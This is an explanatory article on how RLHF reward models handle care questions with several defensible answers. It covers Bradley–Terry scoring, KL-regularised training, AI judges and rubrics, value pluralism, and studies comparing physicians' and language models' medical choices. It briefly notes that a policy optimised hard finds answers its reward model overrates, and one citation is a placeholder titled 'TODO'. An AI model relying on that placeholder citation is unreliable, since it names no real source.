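# Reward models for tasks with several legitimate answers: plural values in care and the pull of convenience

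## How a reward model learns from people's comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of its answers. Developers show people two or more answers and record which they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer in line with those choices, and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Researchers developed the method in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games and soon applied it to text. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 made it famous. It suits tasks where nobody can define a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

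Requests for advice about illness, old age and family fit that description, and they are also hard for the method to handle. Several different answers may be good, but scores put answers in a single order. People also usually judge an answer when they read it, long before anyone knows how the advice turned out. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and said it was unclear how to collect feedback efficiently and without bias, especially for highly subjective preferences and values.

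### A daughter's question

Suppose a daughter writes to the model that her mother has dementia and asks whether her mother should move into residential care. The model can give three answers. Answer A recommends the move, Answer B recommends staying at home with paid help, and Answer C sets out the trade-off between the two and asks what the mother wants.

The daughter's question is a care task, meaning a request whose answer affects the health, dependence, relationships or daily support of the user or someone they look after. An answer is legitimate if a competent, informed and well-meaning person could defend it, even if others would choose differently. Given the few facts she has provided, A, B and C are all legitimate. Many other answers would not be, such as one promising that a supplement will restore her mother's memory.

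Convenience means the speed, ease and immediate satisfaction an answer gives the user, as distinct from its later effects. A and B are convenient because they give the daughter a decision, whereas C leaves her with a hard conversation to have. But a daughter who has already had that conversation, and lies awake over it, may need a plain recommendation, so C is not necessarily the better answer. Convenience has real value, and the worry is only that training may give it more weight than the people concerned would on reflection.

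### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method from OpenAI that later developers built on. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. (A rater is anyone whose judgement enters the data, whether a paid annotator, a professional or a user.) The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts, which are the texts that users send. Raters ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Each pair in this preference data consists of the prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater ranked lower. If a rater had put A above C for the daughter, the reward model would have received that order but not the reasons for it.

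The raters had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer from the text what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's reading could differ from the user's intention. At one point the raters also marked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but the team dropped that item because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

To get from choices to scores, developers use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer 1 has the score r₁ and answer 2 the score r₂, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 is

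P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

A reward model's predicted choices depend only on the differences between answers' scores. Adding ten to every score leaves those predictions unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, and they chose the average score of answers written by their own raters. A score therefore measures how an answer compares with other answers, not whether it is good enough. Comparisons among three excellent answers can produce exactly the same scores as comparisons among three poor ones.

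To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with a small one that outputs a single number. This number, the scalar reward, stands for the whole worth of the answer. They then adjust the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry rule, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). This quantity is close to zero when the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and it grows when the model scores the rejected answer higher. Because the reward model takes the text of an answer as input, it can later score answers that no rater saw.

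This rule makes the substantial assumption that all raters judge answers on the same underlying scale, with small random errors. The score r depends on the prompt and the answer, and the rule has no term for the rater. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in November 2026, writes that each item has a "latent strength" and that people's preferences are a noisy reflection of it. When one rater prefers A for the daughter and another prefers B, the rule treats their votes as noisy measurements of the same quantity, and the fitted scores settle on the gap that best accounts for the mix of votes. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe real feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next, but the standard rule accounts only for the noise. *Structure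 from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also points out that a scalar reward can express only transitive preferences. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, whatever raters choose when they compare A and C directly.

How much harm this does depends on the task. An early application to text, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), reported significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task alike and tried to be consistent, since the questions had no unambiguous right answer. Ouyang and colleagues found better agreement, with raters making the same choice 72.6% of the time. They also split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the raters they had learned from, so a common scale carried over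 quite well to new raters. But all five groups came from the same team of contractors, and about 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which is very different from a decision about a parent's care. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

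### From scores to behaviour

The language model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Developers have normally trained it on example answers beforehand, and this starting model already gives A, B and C some probability each. The policy then produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm shifts probability towards answers that scored well. Raters take no part in this stage, which Ouyang and colleagues ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

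A reward model predicts people's choices well only for text that resembles its training data. Push the policy hard enough towards high scores and it will find answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and what they maximise is

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's, averaged over the answers the policy gives. It equals zero when the two models agree on every probability and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. Developers choose β, a positive number that sets how strongly the policy is penalised for diverging from the starting model.

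*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety by preventing the policy from collapsing onto single high-scoring answers, which is the main concern for the daughter's question.

The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

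Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π₀ the starting model and π the best policy. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), and dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that this policy is the best one, we call the right-hand side π*, solve the equation for r and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy π, the objective for each prompt then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the objective is highest there.

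A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small β turns slight differences in score into large differences in probability. As β approaches zero, the policy gives only the highest-scoring answer. Training multiplies the odds between two answers by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), so halving β squares that factor. If the reward model scores A a little above C, a small enough β makes A nearly the only answer the daughter gets, even if raters were almost evenly divided. The starting model also matters, because an answer it almost never gives needs a very high score to become common.

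Actual training runs only approach this optimum, because nobody can sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving the formula for the reward. Any policy implies a reward equal to β times the logarithm of π/π₀ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the preference data without a separate reward model, though they still rely on the Bradley–Terry rule and its assumption of a shared scale.

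### AI judges, written principles and rubrics

As of 2026, human comparisons supply only part of the training signal. For mathematics and code, developers can often check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. Care tasks allow no such check, and many developers now use language models to judge answers to tasks of this kind. The companies with the leading models have not published their full training methods, as Lambert notes, so the details come mostly from technical reports on open models.

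*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model family from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes abandoning conventional scalar reward models entirely. For tasks that are hard to verify, the developers prepare training data guided by rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. The model being trained also serves as the judge, reasoning about each answer as it evaluates it. The developers report needing only a minimal set of human annotations. The judgement still ends in a score, because the reinforcement learning algorithm requires a number. DeepSeek trains several specialist models in this general way and then trains a final model to imitate them, so the scores shape the final model indirectly.

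Other developers compute the reward differently. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an AI judge compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, and the developers convert the result into a Bradley–Terry win rate and penalize excessive length. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a judge trained partly on human preference data. The judge analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking score. *GLM-5* (2026) lists correctness, "emotional intelligence" and task-specific quality as training objectives, and its developers combine fixed rules, learned reward models and AI judges to pursue them.

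Written principles can also shape a reward model through comparisons. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains them with a long document it calls a constitution, and Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. In the original version of this technique, as Lambert describes it, a language model used a principle to pick the better of two answers, and those picks were then used for RLHF. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated data has low noise and high bias. An AI judge may therefore be more consistent than a group of contractors, but if it favours residential care, it will do so for the daughter's family and every other family that asks.

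Rubrics list considerations separately, which seems to suit plural values better, but developers usually combine the results in the end. One template that Lambert reproduces, for science questions, calls for 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for desirable features and negative weights for common mistakes. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), which concerns models that carry out tasks over many steps, the developers convert rubric results into either 0 or 1. A rubric for the daughter's question might award points for discussing safety at night, for discussing the cost of paid help and for asking what the mother wants. Someone has to decide how many points each is worth, and once a developer adds them up, an answer that never mentions the mother's wishes can make up the lost points by discussing cost.

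## Why care tasks can have several legitimate answers

Competent people will weight the items in a rubric for the daughter's question differently. They will also disagree about the answers for reasons unrelated to values, and more information resolves only some of these disagreements.

### Four reasons for disagreement

Suppose two raters read the daughter's question, and one prefers Answer A (the move into residential care) while the other prefers Answer B (staying at home with paid help).

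Raters may disagree because they lack facts. For example, one rater may believe that the daughter could easily find a night carer, when in her town she could not. Once both raters know this, the disagreement ends, and the first rater turns out to have been wrong.

The two raters may disagree because they pictured different circumstances. The daughter wrote only that her mother has dementia. One rater may have imagined a widow who leaves the gas on, and the other a woman at an early stage whose husband is at home all day. Each may be right about the woman they imagined, since they were answering different questions. A model that knows the circumstances should advise the two families differently.

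People also differ in taste, for example in whether they enjoy communal meals. These differences remain even when everyone has all the facts, but they seldom leave a real dispute about care, because it is usually clear whose taste counts. A rater who would hate a shared dining room has no reason to mark it down for a woman who enjoys company.

Now suppose both raters know everything relevant. They agree that the mother will probably fall if she stays at home, that she would be lonelier in residential care, and that she has said for years that she wants to stay. One thinks sparing her a broken hip matters most, and the other thinks her home and her wishes matter more. They weigh real values differently, and learning more about the case may not bring them to agree. Asking the mother may not settle it either, because they also disagree about how much her wish should count now that dementia affects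 her judgement.

A recorded choice between A and B looks the same whichever of these reasons produced it. For philosophers, only the difference in weighting is relevant to value pluralism, the view that there are several distinct values which cannot all be reduced to one. The opposing view, monism, holds that all apparent values are forms of a single value, such as well-being, or matter only because they contribute to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) accepts that some conflicts come from ignorance or irrationality and do not support pluralism. It also distinguishes pluralism from relativism, since a pluralist need not think that all values or value systems are equally true. Someone who considers A, B and C all legitimate can still reject the answer that promises a cure from a supplement.

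### The values that guide caring

Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that starts from relationships of dependence, such as those between parent and child or nurse and patient. Walsh (2018), in *Caring*, argues that it should be a form of value pluralism. Writers on care ethics have seldom addressed the theory of value directly, and much of their work might suggest that they recognise only one basic value. Walsh thinks this misdescribes what carers do. Several values plausibly guide them, each of which matters in its own right: quality of life, autonomy, dignity, personal development and nurturing relationships. Carers sometimes have to promote one of these at the expense of another.

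The daughter's case shows how this can happen. Paid help at home might protect her mother's autonomy and let her keep playing her own piano, but the daughter might spend every visit managing carers and medicines, with little time left to simply be with her mother. Residential care might restore their relationship and improve the mother's sleep, but she might find it undignified to have strangers wash her. Neither option is best on every count, even if everyone can predict exactly what will happen.

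Walsh argues that pluralism represents caregiving more faithfully than monism does, because pluralism leads us to expect conflicts between values and caregiving is full of them. This is a good reason to keep the five values separate when describing a care decision, but a weaker reason to think they are fundamentally separate, because monists have their own explanations of the same conflicts.

Medicine has a better-known list. Principlism, the framework that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, organises clinical decisions around four principles:

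- Autonomy: respect the patient's wishes and capacity to decide.
- Beneficence: act in the patient's best interest.
- Nonmaleficence: avoid causing foreseeable harm.
- Justice: treat people fairly, including in how benefits, risks and resources fall across patients.

Each principle states a prima facie obligation, meaning it binds unless a weightier obligation overrides it in the case at hand. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* that the framework deliberately leaves the principles unranked. Two doctors can therefore accept all four, agree on the facts and recommend different things. The principles fit hospital decisions better than family ones, because three of them concern the patient and none refers to the bond between mother and daughter, which Walsh counts as a value of its own.

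### Fifty dilemmas, 25 physicians and 12 models

Chandak and colleagues built a test called VALUEPRISM to find out how physicians and language models weigh the four principles in practice. (An older and unrelated dataset has the same name. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, used GPT-4 to generate 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 everyday situations, and called the result ValuePrism. They wanted to counter the tendency of AI systems to fit averages and so wash out conflicts between values.)

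VALUEPRISM has 50 cases, each describing a patient and offering two mutually exclusive recommendations. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding in the brain. The baby might survive, possibly with grave disability, and nobody can yet tell how grave. The two options are to continue intensive care or to remove the breathing tube and provide comfort care. The parents want treatment to continue, while several clinicians worry that it has become disproportionate. Hospital policy and state law permit both options.

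GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that was also tested, drafted the cases from examples in the medical literature. Of the 287 drafts that passed the automated checks, physicians reviewed 110 and rejected 60, often because the decision depended mainly on clinical evidence or because establishing who had authority to decide resolved the dilemma. This removed many of the cases in which missing facts would explain a disagreement. The physicians edited 24 of the 50 cases they kept, and a second physician, who did not know the first one's verdict, had to approve each case.

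Twenty-five physicians in the United States then chose one option in each case, and they disagreed a great deal. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70% of the votes. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.244. Chandak and colleagues also computed the entropy of the votes in each case, which is 0 when everyone picks the same option and 1 when the votes divide evenly. The median was 0.855, which corresponds to an 18 to 7 split.

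In January 2026, the team gave the same cases to 12 language models, ten times each, with a setting that allows answers to vary. They instructed each model to act as an experienced physician and recommend one of the two options. Eleven of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero, meaning each made the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases. The models' recommendations also did not vary more in cases where the physicians were more divided. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' averaged −0.005 across the models and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

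This compares one model's repeated answers with the single answers of 25 different people. A physician asked ten times might be just as consistent, and consistency is usually welcome in a doctor. But a patient who doubts one doctor's priorities can look for another, whereas a single model, as Chandak and colleagues point out, may become the default adviser for a great many people and repeat one pattern of recommendations to all of them.

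The team used another model to label which principles each sentence of the models' answers discussed. On average, the answers mentioned 86% of the principles at stake and gave equal weight to those on either side of the dilemma. A model can therefore describe both sides of a trade-off and still choose the same side every time. When the team removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of the answers still recommended one of the two options. Neither option resembled Answer C, which leaves the decision with the family.

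### How choices reveal weights

To estimate each decision-maker's priorities, Chandak and colleagues labelled every option by whether it promotes a principle (+1), violates it (−1) or is neutral (0). Subtracting option 2's label from option 1's gives a difference Δ for each principle, between −2 and 2. They then fitted four weights, one for each principle, to this equation:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

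The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing option 1 divided by the chance of choosing option 2. The letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice.

Suppose the daughter's question were a case in this test. Moving the mother promotes nonmaleficence, because it prevents falls, and violates autonomy, because she wants to stay. Keeping her at home promotes autonomy, and we assume it is neutral on nonmaleficence. With the move as option 1, Δ_A is −2 and Δ_N is 1. A physician with a weight of 0.5 on autonomy and 0.4 on nonmaleficence has log-odds of −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, or about a 35% chance of recommending the move. If the weight on nonmaleficence were 1.2, the log-odds would be 0.2 and the chance about 55%. The fitting finds the weights that make the choices in all 50 cases most probable.

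The equation is the Bradley–Terry rule, except that an option's score is a weighted sum of its labels and each decision-maker has a separate set of weights. Two physicians can therefore choose differently without either choice counting as noise. But each person's weights on the principles stay the same in every case, so the equation cannot represent a physician for whom autonomy matters more at the end of life than in an infection ward.

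Finally, the team converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. They divided each weight by 0.262, took the exponential of the result, and divided that by the sum of all the exponentials. They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. Because this divisor is so small, modest differences in weight become large differences in share. For example, the physicians' pooled shares of 43.7% for autonomy and 12.9% for justice come from weights only about 0.32 apart.

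| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Physician with the highest autonomy share | 81.3% | 8.1% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Physician with the lowest autonomy share | 16.7% | 54.5% | 12.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
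| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

The team also measured how far each model's profile was from the physicians' pooled profile. Eight of the 12 models were within the distance that covers 95% of individual physicians, though only Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were closer than the median physician. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) were beyond the 95% mark, and all four gave autonomy a much smaller share, between 6.1% and 12.8%. The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. Profiles can also change between versions. When the team tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its autonomy share was 12.0%, about double that of GPT-5.2, and its usual recommendation differed in 6 of the 50 cases. The newer model was also more consistent, giving near-unanimous answers in 92% of cases, against 80% for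 the older one.

The shares depend heavily on the labels. When eight physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, any two agreed 59% of the time on average. Most disagreements were about whether an option involved a principle at all, and only 17% were about whether it promoted or violated the principle. With the new labels, six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only two kept the same order for all four principles. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. It is therefore safer to conclude that GPT-5.2 weighed these cases differently from the panel than to conclude that it ranks justice above nonmaleficence.

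The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres in the United States, and they read the cases in English. Doctors elsewhere might divide differently. Requiring a choice between two options makes the answers comparable, but it leaves out much of what doctors do when they are torn, such as gathering information, consulting colleagues, negotiating with the family or trying something for a week. The daughter can do all of these. Chandak and colleagues also deliberately chose hard cases, so we cannot infer from the results how often medical questions have more than one legitimate answer. The results do show that informed and well-meaning professionals divide sharply over some of them.

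### Do models respond to stated values?

If a model weighs values in a default way, a natural remedy is to tell it how the patient weighs those values. Chandak and colleagues left testing this to future work, citing earlier studies suggesting that models are hard to steer this way. In their closest test, they rewrote the phrases in the cases that expressed values, first keeping the meaning and then reversing it, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other.

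They ran this test on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models saw the original case again, 3% of answers differed from the model's usual choice. With rewording, the rate stayed below 9%, but reversing the meaning raised it to 23%. The models therefore responded much more to the content of the values than to the wording. Still, about three quarters of their recommendations stayed the same after a reversal. Some of that may be reasonable, since other considerations besides the patient's preference may still favour the original option. But a daughter who tells a model that her mother cares about independence above all cannot assume that the advice will change.

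### Is there one right answer that people fail to see?

These results do not prove that care questions have several right answers. Perhaps one option is always best, or the two are exactly tied, and physicians disagree because the question is hard. VALUEPRISM cannot rule this out. All the physicians read the same description, but they may have made different guesses about what it left open, such as how disabled the baby would be. Their shares for autonomy range from 16.7% to 81.3%, which looks like a real difference in priorities, though part of that spread is probably chance because each profile is based on only 50 single choices. Even if the difference is stable, some physicians might have the wrong priorities.

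Philosophers have tested this objection with an argument that does not depend on counting votes. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. Nor do they seem exactly equal, because if they were, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Ruth Chang, a philosopher who has written widely on hard choices, named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, an entry that Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in 2025, sets it out in general form. In the daughter's case, it runs as follows:

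1. Moving the mother is neither better nor worse than keeping her at home.
2. Moving her to the same residence for £10 a month less is better than moving her at the original price.
3. Moving her at the lower price is still not better than keeping her at home.
4. Therefore the original two options are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options must also be better than the other. If the premises are true, none of the three familiar relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between moving and staying. This section follows Andersson and Hsieh's encyclopedia entry in calling such options incommensurable, although Chang uses that word for values that lack a common unit of measurement.

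Incommensurable options are a problem for any scalar reward, because any two scores make one option better or both equal. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* concludes that nobody can represent the order of incommensurable items by assigning each a number. A reward model could give moving and staying the same score, but then the £10 discount would make the discounted option score higher.

The sceptic's best target is the third premise. Suppose the daughter thinks the move might be much better for her mother or much worse, and cannot tell which. Because she is so unsure, a £10 discount would hardly change her mind, even if one option is in fact clearly best. The argument therefore works only if she would still be reluctant to let a small improvement decide the matter once she knew everything. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that in some comparisons this reluctance would remain, because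 the imprecision is "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". Nobody can test this, so the disagreement depends on whose description of perfect knowledge seems more convincing.

Other critics suggest that "better" is a vague word, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. John Broome and others argue that in a hard choice, it is likewise neither true nor false that the move is better. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang replies that an arbitrary stipulation can resolve vagueness but not a hard choice. A club could decide that fewer than a thousand hairs counts as bald, and nothing of substance would remain in dispute. If the daughter stipulated that "better" means "safer", she would still face her original question.

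Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl make the most sweeping objection in *The case for comparability*. They argue that, for every comparative expression in ordinary language, if two things can be compared in some respect, one must be at least as good as the other in that respect. They also argue that denying this would have absurd consequences and would leave patterns of reasoning that seem plainly valid without an explanation. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer one set of these arguments, which assumes that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Developers cannot treat the debate as settled.

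### Options on a par

Chang argues that two options in a hard case can still be comparable when neither is better and they are not equal. She says they may be on a par, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their achievements are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor, and Chang holds that one such small step cannot make two comparable artists incomparable. If so, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. Critics question whether many small steps might together make artists incomparable even though no single step does.

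The same reasoning applies to the mother. A series of residences could start with an excellent one and get slightly worse at each step, ending with one where residents are left unwashed. Staying at home with good help is clearly better than living in the worst residence. By Chang's argument, staying at home is then also comparable with living in the excellent residence, even if neither is better and they are not equal.

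Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, adds that options are comparable or incomparable only in a particular respect. The residence and the mother's home may be easy to rank for safety at night but impossible to rank for her life as a whole. When raters choose the "better" answer without knowing which respect matters, each may judge by a different one.

### The monist's reply

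A monist would object to an earlier step in the argument, which treats autonomy, dignity and the rest as separate values. On this view, they matter because they contribute to one thing, perhaps the well-being of everyone affected. People who disagree about the mother's care are then disagreeing about how much well-being each option would produce, and someone who could measure it would find that one option is best or that the options tie.

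Pluralists such as Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker answer that a person can choose rightly and still reasonably regret the option not taken. If the daughter moves her mother and it goes well, she may still mourn the years her mother could have had at home. That would be strange if she had only chosen more of a good over less of the same good. Thomas Hurka replied that monism can explain such regret too, because one value can have many bearers. Giving ten units of pleasure to one person instead of five to another produces more pleasure, but we can regret that the second person gets none. *Value Pluralism* judges that this explains the feeling without showing that anything of moral value is lost, since on the monist's account only the total counts.

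Monists also claim an advantage in simplicity. If there are five values, we can ask what makes all five valuable, and a monist has an answer. But it is hard to name a single value that is more than a label. "Well-being" may be shorthand for pleasure, health, achievement and other things, which can still conflict with one another. On the other side, *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (2015) reports the worry that on some forms of pluralism, none of our choices would be justified in certain situations.

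This dispute matters less for training a reward model than it may seem. A monist can accept that people should think in terms of several values, because trying to calculate the single value directly often goes badly. And nobody can measure the mother's future well-being under both options, so both answers remain legitimate. The two views differ over what better evidence could achieve. If there is a single best option, more facts and more expert raters should gradually bring judgements together. If the options are on a par, informed people may remain divided indefinitely, and a developer who collects more votes will learn only what proportion of people favour each option.

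### How to choose when neither option is best

The daughter can have a reason to act even when her options are incommensurable. According to Raz, she has good reason to choose either one, since neither is worse than the other. Chang holds that a reasoned choice requires a positive relation between the options, and that parity is such a relation. Chang adds that when a person's existing reasons don't settle the choice, the person can create new ones by committing to an option. Once the family commits to home care, it has reason to make it work, and it need not reconsider because a residence makes a slightly better offer.

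Without some such commitment, a series of defensible choices can end badly. Andersson and Hsieh describe someone who gives up a musical career for a slightly worse legal one, then leaves that for a musical career slightly worse than the first. Each switch seems permissible, yet the person ends up worse off than at the start. A model that drew an answer from the range of physicians' opinions each time it was asked could lead the daughter through a similar series. It might recommend the residence in March and home care in May. Each answer would be legitimate on its own, but her mother would have moved twice.

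## What preference data records when raters disagree

A developer who wants a model to respect several legitimate answers has to learn about them from preference data, but a typical entry records only which answer a rater chose and which they rejected. For example, a retired nurse working as a rater might see the daughter's question with Answer A (the move into residential care) and Answer C (the trade-off, and a question about what the mother wants). She thinks either would help, but chooses A because the daughter sounds exhausted and A is easier to act on. Another rater thinks both answers are poor and that C is much worse because it dodges the question, so he also chooses A. Both entries list A as chosen and C as rejected.

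### What a forced choice leaves out

Some interfaces let people decline to choose. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models, a user can pick a winner or call a draw. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined three datasets from the site and found that roughly 30–40% of the comparisons in each were draws. *TODO* (2024) reports 29.4% for another dataset from the site.

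A draw does not necessarily mean that a question has two legitimate answers. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the users' questions, and draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. For example, both models can correctly name the capital of France. The most subjective questions were more likely to produce a winner, so people may well pick a favourite on questions where several answers are defensible. The gap between the two models' overall ratings hardly affected the chance of a draw. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports more ties between evenly matched models, but it compares averages for each pair of models, and these can clearly show an effect that is small in single comparisons.

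Raters who see no difference between two answers must still pick one if they can't mark a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that they choose at random, and concludes that the learned reward misstates how strongly people prefer one answer. Suppose 60 of 100 raters find A and C equally good, 30 prefer A and 10 prefer C. Under a forced choice the 60 split evenly, A wins by 60 to 40, and the Bradley–Terry rule puts A ahead by log(60/40), or 0.41. If only the 40 raters with a preference had voted, A's lead would have been log(30/10), or 1.10. The fact that most raters found the two answers equally good can't be recovered from either number.

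A rater's click also doesn't record how much the choice mattered. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two models on three prompts. One model avoids a critical medical error on the first prompt, and the other has slightly better spelling and style on the remaining two, so the second model wins 2 to 1. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only wins and losses can always find the model its developer would prefer, because wins and losses don't show how large a gain on one prompt would make up for a loss on another. The Bradley–Terry rule infers the strength of a preference from the share of raters who choose an answer, but that share can mislead. Nearly everyone prefers a text without a spelling mistake to the same text with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the rule gives both improvements about the same value.

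As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay for the better answer, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Raters said that naming a sum took only 6–10% longer than making a plain choice. A model trained on the sums predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone, so the sums held information that the choices lacked. But the raters never paid, and they were valuing answers to other people's questions, so a stranger's offer of £5 for Answer A may have little to do with what the advice is worth to the mother.

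Preference data also omits the rater's reasons. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that people's values vary with their situation in three ways: how they interpret a value, would act on it and rank it against other values. One rater may choose Answer B (staying at home with paid help) to protect the mother's dignity, because he imagines strangers washing her in a residence. Another may choose Answer A, also for the sake of dignity, because she imagines the daughter having to wash her mother. Their choices look like a conflict between two values, although both raters were thinking of dignity.

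### Rating each answer separately

Developers can avoid the forced choice by asking raters to judge each answer separately. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in Malaysia. They chose the country because people there often judge a question from different cultural, religious or regional standpoints. Even the year of independence has two defensible answers, 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

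The team took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used a language model to turn them into prompts about value-laden situations. Some prompts were distinctly local, such as those about solidarity with Gaza at work, a village proverb, and the use of Malay in a private company. Three models each answered every prompt. Twenty participants marked answers as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. They could accept all three answers to a prompt or none. Three participants had judged the answers to each of the 107 prompts that remained after filtering, so two acceptances made a majority.

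On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers won majority acceptance. Only one did on 21 prompts, and none did on the remaining prompt. Individual participants accepted more than one answer 70% of the time and rejected all three in 6 of 321 cases. On the question about Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted an answer that gave pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business custom. A rule that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the second.

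Chua and colleagues describe this loss with two definitions. For a prompt x, the single winner y* is the answer with the highest share of acceptances. The valid set V(x) contains every answer that is acceptable from some legitimate standpoint, however few people hold it. Whenever V(x) has more than one member, choosing y* drops at least one valid answer. For the daughter's question, V(x) would include A, B and C, but not the answer that promises a cure from a supplement, even if two of three raters accepted it. Popularity does not define V(x), but the team could not observe the set directly and used majority support as a stand-in.

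The 79% follows from how readily participants accepted answers, and does not show that they agreed about which ones deserved acceptance. They accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65%. If each participant had accepted answers at random at that rate, an answer would have won a majority with probability 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³, or about 0.72. By the same formula, at least two of three answers would have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The team checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found that participants who accepted more answers were no less likely to side with the majority, but random acceptance would produce that result as well. Unanimous support for two or more answers was only slightly more common than expected by chance, at 21.5% of prompts against about 18%.

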